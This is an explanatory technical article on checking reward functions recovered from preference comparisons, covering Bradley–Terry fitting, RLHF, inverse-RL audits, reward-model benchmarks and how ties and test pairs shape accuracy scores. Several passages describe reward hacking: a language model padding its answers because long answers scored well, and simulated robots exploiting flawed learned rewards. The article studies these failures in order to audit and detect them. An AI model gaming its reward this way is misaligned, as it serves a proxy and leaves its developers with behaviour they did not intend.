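# Pairwise Accuracy and AUROC as Tests of a Reward Function Recovered from Comparisons

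## Recovering a reward from comparisons and checking it

A reward function assigns a number to each output that a language model might produce for a prompt, with higher numbers for better outputs. Developers train models against reward functions, and researchers sometimes try to reconstruct the reward function behind a model that someone else has trained. Both groups usually estimate the function from comparisons, which are pairs of outputs in which one counts as better. The estimate may rank outputs in the wrong order, so anyone relying on it has to check it against some standard. The usual checks are pairwise accuracy and AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve.

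### A prompt and two outputs

In January 2022 OpenAI announced InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 trained further to follow instructions. Jan Leike, then head of the company's alignment research, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). When a user asks GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might set out the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. InstructGPT replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth for everyone to see.

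Let x be the prompt, y₁ the reply about pictures and y₂ the reply about physics. If someone judges y₁ to be better, their judgement gives a preference pair, which is two outputs for the same prompt with one marked as preferred. A reward function r matches that judgement if r(x, y₁) > r(x, y₂).

A policy is a model viewed as a probability distribution over its outputs, where π(y | x) is the probability that the model answers prompt x with output y. GPT-3 and InstructGPT are both policies. Each could in principle produce y₁ or y₂, but InstructGPT's further training moved probability from answers like y₂ to answers like y₁.

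The reference reward, r*, is the reward function or set of labels that the evaluator treats as the truth. The recovered reward, r̂ (read "r-hat"), is the reward function estimated from comparisons.

### From choices to numbers

People who compare outputs do not always agree, so a method for estimating rewards needs some account of how a reward gives rise to a choice. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item a hidden strength p > 0 and sets the chance that item 1 beats item 2 at p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) rewrites each strength as p = eʳ, where r can be any number. The chance of preferring y₁ then becomes a function of the difference between two rewards:

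P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Suppose the reference reward is 2.0 for the Moon pictures and 0.5 for the physics, a difference of 1.5. Then σ(1.5) = 1 / (1 + 0.223) = 0.82. Under the model, about 82 of 100 people who compare the two answers would choose the pictures. Equal rewards would give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 3 would give 0.95.

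Estimation runs the formula backwards. The evaluator has N preference pairs, each with a preferred output y⁺ and a rejected output y⁻, and looks for the r̂ that makes the recorded choices most probable. In practice that means minimising the negative log-likelihood:

L(r̂) = −(1/N) Σ log σ( r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻) )

The quantity inside σ is the margin, the recovered reward of the preferred output minus that of the rejected one. A pair with a margin of 1.5 adds 0.20 to the sum. If r̂ ranks the two outputs in the wrong order, with a margin of −1.5, the pair adds 1.70. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) correctly describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, although the function that computes r̂ is usually a large neural network.

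The Bradley–Terry model is an assumption that real choices may not satisfy. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, asked people to compare short stretches of behaviour in a simulated grid world. The standard version of the model, which adds up the rewards along each stretch, predicted the answers less well than a version that scored how far each stretch fell short of optimal decisions. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that when no reward function fits the choices exactly, minimising the loss picks the Bradley–Terry model whose probabilities are closest to the real ones, averaged over the pairs in the data.

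### Learning a reward, and finding one that someone else used

Researchers fit rewards to comparisons for two purposes. One is to train a model, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on those answers. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine outputs for the same prompt, covering some 33,000 prompts in all. A ranking of four outputs contains 6 preference pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so each pair took little labeling work. The researchers fitted r̂ to these pairs with the loss above. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the policy to maximize the score from r̂ minus a penalty for drifting away from the policy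 they had started with. A coefficient β sets the size of the penalty.

Here r* stands for whatever led the contractors to choose as they did, and their choices are the only evidence of it.

The other purpose is to find out what a finished model was rewarded for. The training reward may be secret or poorly understood, and it may have taught the model to exploit some flaw, for instance by padding its answers because long answers scored well. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, want to recover the reward so that they can find and remove such flaws. The general technique is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from the behaviour of an agent assumed to pursue it. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) points out that IRL ordinarily starts from expert demonstrations, whereas RLHF starts from preferences. With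 language models, an auditor can turn the demonstrations into preferences by giving the same prompt to the trained model and to the model as it was before training, then marking the trained model's output as preferred.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) give a minimal example of this method in *Insights from the Inverse*. They taught a language model of 70 million parameters to complete sentences of the form "The {entity} is {adjective}" with both insulting and inoffensive adjectives. They then trained it with a reward for inoffensive adjectives, so that completions such as "horrible" were replaced by ones such as "pleasant". They tried to recover that reward from the model's outputs alone, treating inoffensive completions from after the training as better than insulting ones from before it. Instead of the Bradley–Terry loss, they used one that grows with the size of the error and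 is doubled when an insulting output scores higher than an inoffensive one. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) uses the Bradley–Terry model for the same task and estimates a distribution of plausible rewards instead of a single one.

In RLHF, "preferred" therefore means that a person liked the output, whereas in an IRL audit it means that the output came from the trained model, whether or not anyone liked it. If the training rewarded padding, a faithful r̂ will reward padding too. A high score on a fidelity test then indicates that the audit has worked, but not that the model's goal was good.

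There is a mathematical reason to expect the device to work. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write out the policy that best satisfies the RLHF objective, with its reward and its penalty. It multiplies the old probability of each output by e to the power r*(x, y)/β, then divides by a number Z(x) that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

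r*(x, y) = β log( π_trained(y | x) / π_before(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The reward that shaped a model can be expressed in terms of the ratio of its new probabilities to its old ones, and fitting a Bradley–Terry model recovers this ratio. Pukdee and colleagues show that if preferred and rejected outputs come independently from two distributions, the fitted score is the logarithm of the ratio of those distributions. An auditor who samples separately from the two models meets that condition. The audit therefore returns r*(x, y)/β plus a term that depends only on the prompt, if training reached its optimum, the auditor has plenty of samples, and r̂ is flexible enough to fit them.

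Suppose the model before training gave the Moon pictures a probability of 0.01 and the physics 0.04, and the trained model gives them 0.08 and 0.01. (Real probabilities for whole answers are far smaller, but only the ratios matter.) The pictures became 8 times as likely and the physics a quarter as likely. The logarithms of those ratios are 2.08 and −1.39, a gap of 3.47. The true gap in reward was 0.35 if the developer trained with β = 0.1, or 1.73 with β = 0.5. The outputs are identical in both cases, so an auditor who has only the outputs can't tell which gap is the true one. Beigi and colleagues drop β when they rearrange the equation, which amounts to measuring reward in units of β.

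### Why nobody simply subtracts one reward from the other

The average difference between the scores that r̂ and r* give to some outputs would mean very little, even though it is the natural check when r* is available for a test.

One obstacle is a constant that depends on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula contains only differences between rewards for the same prompt, so adding any number C(x) to every reward for prompt x leaves the probabilities unchanged. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, call the model "underdetermined" for this reason. More comparisons of the same kind do not help, because the constant cancels in each one. The ambiguity does not harm training, since Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards that differ only by such constants lead to the same optimal policy under the RLHF objective. But it makes subtraction an unreliable way to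 compare two reward functions, because the result can include these arbitrary constants.

The other obstacle is scale. In an audit, the unknown β rescales every difference. In RLHF, larger differences produce more lopsided votes, so the votes carry some information about scale, but only if we assume that people choose with a fixed amount of randomness. Knox and colleagues note that scaling the reward has the same effect as changing that amount. The reference may also have its own units. For example, Bou and colleagues use the sign-reversed output of a toxicity classifier as r*.

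The table adds a second prompt, a question about the capital of France, and compares a reference reward with two recovered ones. The first equals the reference plus a constant for each prompt, +5 for the Moon and −4 for France. The second equals half the reference plus the same constants.

| Prompt | Output | r* | r̂, shifted | r̂, halved and shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon landing | pictures | 2.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
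| Moon landing | physics | 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.25 |
| Capital of France | Paris | 3.0 | −1.0 | −2.5 |
| Capital of France | Lyon | −1.0 | −5.0 | −4.5 |

The shifted reward differs from r* by 4.5 on average, yet it predicts every choice with the same probability as r*: 0.82 for the Moon and 0.98 for France. Halving the reward changes these probabilities to 0.68 and 0.88. Both recovered rewards still score the better answer to each question higher. Across prompts, however, they score the physics lecture far above "Paris", while r* scores "Paris" higher.

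Developers have several ways of setting the constants. Ouyang and colleagues shift the whole reward function so that their contractors' sample answers have an average reward of zero, which sets one overall level but leaves the differences between prompts unchanged. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to take medians over several reward models, which makes no sense if each has its own constants, so they added a term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which fits Bradley–Terry scores to a coding model's attempts at a task, standardises the scores within groups of attempts at the same task. These conventions make rewards easier to handle, but they do not recover the constant that r* had. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) instead defines a distance between reward functions that ignores differences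 of no consequence.

### Checking the order

Most evaluators use a simpler test that checks only order. If r̂ equals r* times some positive number plus a constant for each prompt, then r̂ ranks the outputs for any one prompt exactly as r* does. Bou and colleagues use the term "preference fidelity", which here means how closely the recovered reward's ordering of outputs matches the reference's. Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the recovered reward scores the preferred output higher. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. On both measures, guessing scores about 0.5 and a perfect order scores 1. Both recovered rewards in the table have a pairwise accuracy of 1.

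Real recovered rewards fall short of a perfect score, and what a score of, say, 0.90 establishes depends first on the source of the labels. If the labels are individual human choices, even r* would get only about 82% of pairs like the Moon example right, because 18% of people choose the physics. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Their reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other contractors with 69.6%. A score of 0.90 on labels like these would be a reason to look for a mistake. If the labels come from a known reward function without noise, 0.90 means that the recovered reward misorders one pair in ten, and the evaluator cannot tell from the score which pairs those are.

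Two recovered rewards with equal scores are not necessarily interchangeable. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models of each size on the same preference data, differing only in their random seeds. At every size, the standard deviation of their accuracies was below one percentage point on both summaries and helpful dialogue. But when the models were used to choose the best of 16 new outputs for each prompt, two models with different pretraining seeds chose different outputs more than half the time.

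## Choosing the reference and the test pairs

Every pairwise accuracy depends on which pairs are in the test and on the reference that decides which output of each pair is better. If an evaluator changes either, the same r̂ can get a different score. Pukdee and colleagues build this into their definition of accuracy. They take a test distribution Q, from which the evaluator draws a prompt x and then two outputs, y and y′, independently of each other:

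Acc_Q(r̂) = the probability, over draws from Q, that r̂(x, y) − r̂(x, y′) has the same sign as r*(x, y) − r*(x, y′)

Q might cover all possible outputs evenly or concentrate on the outputs that matter for the task. An accuracy reported without its Q and r* is hard to interpret.

### Four kinds of reference

In a simulation, r* can be an explicit formula. Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding DINO*, trained a small network to estimate a robot arm's reward from two camera images and a written goal, such as opening a door. The simulator computes the true reward from the exact positions of the arm and the objects, so the researchers could label which of any two moments in a task had the higher reward. A known reward gives labels without noise and lets the evaluator train a policy with r̂, then evaluate that policy with r*. Such a test can validate a method of recovering rewards, but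 it can't show that the method will work on human choices, which follow no known formula.

For language models, the nearest equivalent is a task with checkable answers. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) took prompts from existing tests of mathematics, coding and other skills, and sampled 32 answers to each from the same model. They then marked every answer right or wrong with the test's own checking code. These labels are objective but have only two levels, so they can't be used to test whether r̂ ranks two correct answers properly.

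An evaluator can also use a strong reward model instead of people to label the test pairs. To compare reward models trained on four preference datasets by the same standard, Pukdee and colleagues relabelled a single set of test pairs with the openly available Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. This is cheaper than human labelling, and because the reference model scores each output, the evaluator can measure the gap between two outputs as well as their order. However, the reference model's mistakes are treated as correct labels, and r̂ may make the same mistakes.

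*PoEM* (2026), a study of how to predict the results of reinforcement learning, shows how much reward models from one family can have in common. A weighted sum of scores from five smaller Skywork models, which learned from the same preference data as the 8B Skywork model, explained 87% of the variation in the 8B model's scores among answers to the same prompt. A weighted sum of scores from nine reward models from other groups explained only 55%. The five Skywork models also did better on a standard benchmark than the models from other groups that had listed scores, so shared data may not account for the whole difference. Even so, agreement between r̂ and a stand-in means less if both learned from the same comparisons.

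Human labels are the natural reference when r̂ should reflect what people want. Frick and colleagues assembled 16,038 votes that 6,120 people cast on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. But people often disagree. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) write in *Diffusion Reward Models* that annotators agree on only about 63% of the pairs in Anthropic-HH, a widely used preference dataset. They argue that much disagreement is systematic, because people differ in their values and in how they weigh helpfulness against harmlessness.

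Pooled votes can validate r̂ as a summary of a population, but not as a model of any particular person. Suppose 60% of users want short answers and 40% want detailed ones. An r̂ that always scores the short answer higher will match 60% of the votes. No single reward function can do better on these pairs, yet this one ranks them against the preferences of the same 40% of users every time. *UXBench Pro* (2026) makes the related criticism that current benchmarks mainly test correctness or general usefulness, not whether a reward model captures what different users prefer.

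The fourth kind of reference is the source of the output, as in an IRL audit that marks the trained model's output as preferred to the base model's. The auditor needs no judges and can produce as many pairs as the budget allows. What these labels can validate depends on what a reward fitted to them contains.

### What source labels measure

Pukdee and colleagues start from the data and make no assumption about how anyone chose. Let P(x, y, y′) be the probability that a record in the dataset has prompt x, preferred output y and rejected output y′. They define the conditional preference distribution as

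ω(y ≻ y′ | x) = P(x, y, y′) / ( P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y) )

This is the chance that y is labeled "preferred", given that y and y′ are paired. The definition doesn't require a person with a preference, so it also applies to source labels.

It also explains why an audit recovers the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. Let the preferred output come from a distribution p₊ and the rejected output, independently, from p₋. Then P(x, y, y′) is the probability of the prompt times p₊(y | x) times p₋(y′ | x). The odds that y is the preferred output are

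P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = [ p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x) ] ÷ [ p₊(y′ | x) / p₋(y′ | x) ]

Taking logarithms turns the right-hand side into a difference between two scores, as the Bradley–Terry model requires. Each output's score is its log density ratio, log( p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x) ).

In the Moon example, the trained model supplies the pictures and the base model supplies the physics with probability 0.08 × 0.04 = 0.0032. The reverse happens with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The odds are 32 to 1, so ω is 0.97. The log of the odds is 3.47, which equals the gap between the two scores calculated earlier.

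Conversely, whenever the Bradley–Terry model fits ω exactly, some pair of independent distributions would produce the same ω. But not every dataset has such an ω. Pukdee and colleagues give the example of preferred answers written by editing the rejected ones, which makes the two outputs depend on each other.

When no reward function fits people's choices exactly, the one recovered depends on which pairs the dataset contains. For example, people might choose answer A over B two times in three, B over C two times in three, and C over A two times in three. No reward function can reproduce this cycle. If the dataset compares all three pairs equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives the answers equal rewards and predicts 0.5 for every choice. If the dataset contains no A–C pairs, the best fit places A above B and B above C, each by log 2, which matches the choices on those two pairs exactly.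 But it also predicts that people will choose A over C 80% of the time, when they actually do so 33% of the time. A test without A–C pairs would not reveal this error.

Pukdee and colleagues checked this behaviour on synthetic data with 16 items. They altered a set of choice probabilities so that no reward function could reproduce them, while keeping the best-fitting reward unchanged. With 131,072 comparisons, the fitted rewards were about equally close to the best-fitting reward in the original and altered versions. The average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points in the original version and 6.6 in the altered one. Most of the error remaining in the altered version would persist even with more data.

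An audit's independent draws avoid this problem, but the log density ratio still reflects everything that changed between the two models. An auditor who compared InstructGPT with GPT-3, for example, would recover the combined effects of fine-tuning on contractors' answers and the reinforcement learning that followed. The equation that links the ratio to the training reward holds only if reinforcement learning started from the base model used in the ratio.

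Even with the right base model, a reward can pass a test on source-labelled pairs by detecting which model wrote the text. Suppose 90% of the trained model's answers contain a bulleted list, against 10% of the base model's. Let r̂ be 1 for answers with bullets and 0 for the rest. Then r̂ ranks the trained model's answer higher in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs, ranks it lower in 1%, and ties in the other 18%. If ties count half, its accuracy is 90%. Training may have rewarded bullets, in which case r̂ captures part of what was rewarded. But bullets may instead be a by-product of a reward for clear explanations, and the test cannot distinguish these cases.

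A better test compares two outputs from the same model, labeled by r* or another reference that doesn't depend on the source. Because both outputs have the same source, it can't be used to predict the label. If bullets are unrelated to r*, the bullet-counting reward's accuracy drops to about 50%. Researchers can run this test when they trained the model and know r*. In an audit of someone else's model, r* is unavailable, so the auditor must rely on evidence that the same method worked on models with known rewards.

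### How difficulty moves the score

Pairs also differ in how far apart their outputs' true rewards are. Pukdee and colleagues point out that r̂ orders a pair correctly whenever its error in the difference between the two rewards is smaller than the true difference, so it can make larger errors on widely separated pairs and still order them correctly. In one of their experiments, they spaced the 16 items' rewards evenly without changing the order, which widened the smallest gaps. Rewards fitted to the evenly spaced items were more accurate, especially with few comparisons, and the improvement was largest on the pairs that had been closest together.

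Krack and colleagues measured accuracy at different gaps in the true reward, after scaling the reward and leaving out pairs that differed by less than 0.01. Accuracy was above 80% for gaps between 0.06 and 0.7. It was lower for the narrowest gaps, as expected, but it also fell for gaps wider than 0.7. They attribute the drop at wide gaps to their data collection, in which the expert policy switched to random actions once it had solved a task. An object might then slip out of the gripper, so two nearly identical images could have very different rewards. A wide gap in r* therefore makes a pair easy only if r̂'s inputs include the features that create the gap.

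The mix of test pairs can affect accuracy as much as the quality of r̂ does. Suppose a recovered reward orders 95% of wide-gap pairs correctly and 60% of narrow-gap pairs. It scores 91.5% on a test where 90% of the pairs are wide-gap, and 67% on a test where only 20% are. Reporting accuracy separately for wide-gap and narrow-gap pairs avoids this problem.

A change of task can have a larger effect. Krack and colleagues trained their model on tasks that included opening a drawer but not closing one. When they tested it on closing a drawer, accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.51. They attribute the drop to the reference, because the simulator's reward for closing a drawer is mostly all-or-nothing and stays near zero while the arm moves at random. The model's ordering held up better on expert attempts, where its rank correlation with the true reward (1 for a perfect order, 0 for an unrelated one) fell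 from 0.94 to 0.72.

### Held-out pairs can share the training flaw

Evaluators usually set aside some pairs during training and test r̂ on them. This detects a reward that has merely memorised its training data, but not one that relies on a misleading pattern also present in the held-out pairs.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with simulated robots whose true reward, r*, they knew. They trained an expert policy on r* and varied how often it acted at random, from never to always, to get attempts of varying quality. All possible pairs of 324 attempts made up the 52,326 training pairs, and all possible pairs of another 60 made up the 1,770 test pairs. They labelled every pair using r*, then fitted r̂ and trained a new policy on it for a million steps.

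| Task | Test accuracy of r̂ | Success of policy trained on r̂ | Success of policy trained on r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the policy trained on r̂ scored higher under r̂ than the policy trained on r* did, so weak reinforcement learning does not explain the failures. For the reaching arm, the scores were 45.0 and 3.4, while the true rewards were −42.7 and −5.6. The arm had learned to spin quickly because speed and reward had a slight positive correlation in the training data.

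The feeding task shows most clearly why the test pairs didn't help. The robot was supposed to bring a spoon to a person's mouth, and almost every attempt in the data approached from the front. Let d be the spoon's distance in centimetres in front of the mouth, negative behind it. A simplified true reward is −|d|, which is highest at the mouth. The recovered reward behaved more like −d. At 10 cm and 2 cm in front, both functions give −10 and −2, so they rank the two positions the same way. At 5 cm behind, the true reward is −5 and the recovered one is +5. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. Test pairs from in front of the face can't be used to distinguish the two functions, however many there are.

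Tien and colleagues also found that the choice of test distribution can reverse a comparison between two recovered rewards. They fitted one reward for the feeding task to perfect labels and another to labels with simulated human error, then measured how far each was from r* using a distance that ignores inconsequential differences between rewards. The reward fitted to the imperfect labels was closer to r* on the data used for reward learning (0.136 against 0.165), but further away on the situations that arose during reinforcement learning (0.164 against 0.130).

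More data helped in some cases. As the training set for feeding grew from 780 pairs to 52,326, test accuracy rose from 89.1% to 97.6% and the new policy's success rose from 5.7% to 60.3%. For scratching, success stayed below 2% at every training-set size. In a running task, the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which r̂ received directly as an input. The rewards learned from the larger datasets scored the expert about as high as the new policy, or higher. A reward with high accuracy on held-out pairs may therefore be sound or badly flawed.

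Pukdee and colleagues describe this risk in general terms with a quantity they call connectivity. Two candidate reward functions, f and g, may disagree about the training pairs and about outputs from the test distribution Q. Connectivity is the amount of the first disagreement divided by the amount of the second, minimized over all f and g that the learner could choose between. A value near zero means that two rewards can be almost alike in training and differ widely on Q. The functions −|d| and −d are such a pair if Q includes positions behind the head. If Q excludes those positions, the measurement does not detect the disagreement, even though the flaw is still there.

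They computed the quantity for reward models trained on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions.

| Training data | Connectivity to test set (× 10⁻⁴) | Average gap between learned rewards | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.14 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

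HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety, which helps explain their low connectivity to general instructions and their lower accuracy. Connectivity and accuracy are only loosely related, since PKU-SafeRLHF has the lowest connectivity but slightly higher accuracy than HH-RLHF. Four datasets are too few to establish a rule, but they show that a reward model's accuracy on its own kind of data may not carry over to other kinds.

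### How benchmarks build harder pairs

Developers often compare language reward models on public benchmarks. Early benchmarks tended to pair a better answer from a strong model with a worse one from a weak model. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) argue in *RM-Bench* that a reward model can do well on such pairs by recognising the strong model's style, which is the same problem that arises with source labels.

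RM-Bench takes both answers in most pairs from the same model, GPT-4o, and the wrong answer contains a subtle error. In one pair, the correct answer explains that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong answer replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". A reward model that Liu and colleagues tested gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, but it gave a longer version of the wrong answer 4.66.

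To separate substance from style, the benchmark has three versions of each answer: a short one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every correct version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the three "normal" comparisons, both answers have the same style. The correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted in the three "easy" comparisons, and the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted in the three "hard" ones. A reward that increased with length and formatting and ignored everything else would score 100% on easy pairs, 50% on normal pairs if ties count half, and 0% on hard pairs. Its average would be 50%, the same as random guessing, even though it would always prefer the longer or more heavily formatted answer when the two differed in style.

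Unlike the feeding test, this design includes pairs where the misleading pattern, here style, favors the wrong response. In 2024 the model with the highest average, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on easy pairs, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. Scores have since risen a great deal, and *Skill-RM* (2026) lists an average of 92.8% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. But newly trained models can still do poorly on hard pairs. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model trained on a standard preference dataset scored 87.6% on easy pairs and 42.4% on hard ones before any attempt to remove its biases.

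RM-Bench still leaves some clues about which model wrote each response. For dangerous requests, GPT-4o wrote the refusals that count as correct, while a different model without safety training wrote the harmful replies, so a reward model could again raise its score by recognising the writer. The 2024 leader scored 95.7% on safety and about 60% on mathematics. Recognising the writer may explain part of that gap, but refusals and harmful replies are also easy to tell apart by their content.

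*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes the task harder because it requires picking the one correct answer among four. Guessing scores 25%, which leaves more room between chance and a good model. The score is also stricter than pairwise accuracy. If r̂ ranks the correct answer above two of the wrong ones and below the third, it has ordered two of three pairs correctly but gets no credit for the prompt.

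The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, and about 70% of them are previously unpublished requests from real users. The labels come from several kinds of reference. Code checks whether an answer obeys an exact instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u". Two language models must agree before an answer counts as factually accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers checked every mathematics item by hand. For the Focus area, they produced wrong answers by having a model answer a slightly altered prompt, and they verified the method without checking every item. The Ties area has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one, without large differences among the right answers.

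The average therefore combines quite different tests. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B averages 84.1%, but scores 98.4% on Focus and 66.3% on exact instructions. *Skill-RM* reports an average of 85.0% for its own system, built on Qwen3.5-27B. On RM-Bench, however, the Skywork model is ahead, with 92.8% against 91.5%. Neither benchmark settles which reward model is better for a different purpose.

Frick and colleagues criticise the use of deliberately constructed errors because these may not resemble the mistakes models make on their own. They instead pair right and wrong answers from the 32 that one model gave to the same prompt. They generally discarded prompts where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were right, which removes many lucky guesses and trivial questions. The best of the reward models and language-model judges they tested in 2024 averaged 69% on these pairs. Natural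 errors are more realistic, but constructed ones let an evaluator change one feature at a time, so both are useful in a thorough test.

### Assembling a test set

The first step is to choose prompts from the setting where someone will use r̂. If the prompts have been published, the reward model or its underlying language model may have already trained on them. Malik and colleagues checked their prompts for overlap with twenty common evaluations.

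Each test pair should contain two outputs from the same model, and the full set of pairs should cover several models. Frick and colleagues used four. If r̂ will guide training, some pairs should come from the policy to be trained, since r̂'s accuracy on that policy's outputs can differ from its accuracy on other models' outputs.

The evaluator then sorts the pairs into difficulty bands. If r* is numerical, the bands can be based on the size of the reward gap. If the labels are only right or wrong, the bands can be based on the share of a model's answers to each prompt that were right, or on how well style matches correctness. Each pattern that r̂ might have learned by mistake should have its own band of pairs in which the pattern favors the worse output. For example, an evaluator who suspects that r̂ rewards padding needs pairs in which the shorter answer is better.

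Training and test data should be split by prompt, so that all pairs for a prompt fall on the same side. A random split would put some pairs from a single contractor's ranking in the training set and others in the test set. If the training set shows that A beats B and B beats C, a reward that has memorised those two results will also get A against C right. Tien and colleagues took the equivalent precaution by drawing their test pairs from separate attempts. Their results show that this prevents leakage but doesn't add situations that are missing from both sets.

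Last, the labels need to come from a reference that had no part in producing r̂. This rules out a stand-in reward model trained on the same comparisons, and also the source of the text if r̂ was trained on source labels. Where no single reference is good enough, an evaluator can use two with different weaknesses, as Frick and colleagues did with human votes and checkable answers. Votes reflect people's taste but can favour a confidently stated error, which an automatic check would catch, though the check does not measure how well the answer reads.

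## Computing pairwise accuracy

Once the N test pairs have labels, the evaluator can compute pairwise accuracy. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, define accuracy as

Acc(r̂) = (1/N) × [ number of pairs with r̂(x, y⁺) > r̂(x, y⁻) + ½ × number of pairs with r̂(x, y⁺) = r̂(x, y⁻) ]

Pairwise accuracy is the share of positive margins plus half the share of zero margins. A reward function that orders every pair backwards scores 0, and one that gives every output the same number scores 0.5.

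### Averaging over pairs or over prompts

The formula gives every pair the same weight, so prompts with many outputs count for more. A prompt with nine ranked outputs has 36 pairs, while one with four has 6. If r̂ orders 27 of the 36 pairs and all of the 6 correctly, its accuracy over pairs is 33/42 ≈ 0.79. Its accuracy is 0.75 on the first prompt and 1 on the second, so the average over prompts is 0.875. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy over a set of prompts as this average, which keeps a few heavily sampled prompts from dominating the result.

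Benchmarks often average over subject areas as well. Malik and colleagues weight the six areas in RewardBench 2 equally, although Focus has 495 prompts and Ties has 102. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B averages 84.1% with equal weights. Weighting areas by their number of prompts would raise this to 88.7%, because the model does best in two of the largest areas.

### Ties

Papers differ in how they score ties. Suppose r̂ orders 70 of 100 pairs correctly, orders 10 wrongly, and gives equal scores in the other 20. Accuracy is 0.80 if ties get half credit, 0.70 if they count as errors, and 70/80 = 0.875 if they are dropped. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), which has a language model grade each answer against a list of criteria, counts both ties and invalid judgments as errors.

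How ties are counted matters a great deal for rewards with few possible values, such as a grade from 1 to 5, but hardly at all for a neural network that outputs a long decimal, since exact ties are then rare. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) reports tie rates for automatic scores of English-to-German translations. Metric-X, which predicts a decimal, tied on 0.7% of pairs, while a method that asked GPT-4 for a grade tied on 69.6%. Dropping tied pairs would reward a method for tying on the pairs that are hard for it to rank.

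The reference can have ties too. Deutsch and colleagues give an example with six translations that people scored 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2, so 6 of the 15 pairs are tied. One automatic metric scores the translations 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, and a second scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. On the nine pairs that people scored differently, the first metric gets eight right and the second gets all nine. If all 15 pairs count and a metric gets credit for matching a tie, the first metric's accuracy rises to 14/15 = 0.93 and the second's falls to 9/15 = 0.60. Deutsch and colleagues prefer to keep all the pairs. To be fair to metrics that output decimals, they use tie calibration, which introduces ties into a metric's scores where that improves its agreement with people.

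Most preference datasets contain only pairs with a winner, and there is some reason to leave human ties out. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared the same 120 pairs of answers. In 63% of their disagreements, one annotator called a tie and another picked a side. When both picked a side, they agreed well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.68 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). This suggests that human ties are less reliable labels than human choices of a winner, at least for answers of this kind.

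### Order without size

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores for each prompt. It therefore doesn't change if we replace every score r̂(x, y) with g_x(r̂(x, y)), where g_x is any strictly increasing function and may differ between prompts. The two outputs in a pair share a prompt, so the same function applies to both scores and preserves their order, including ties.

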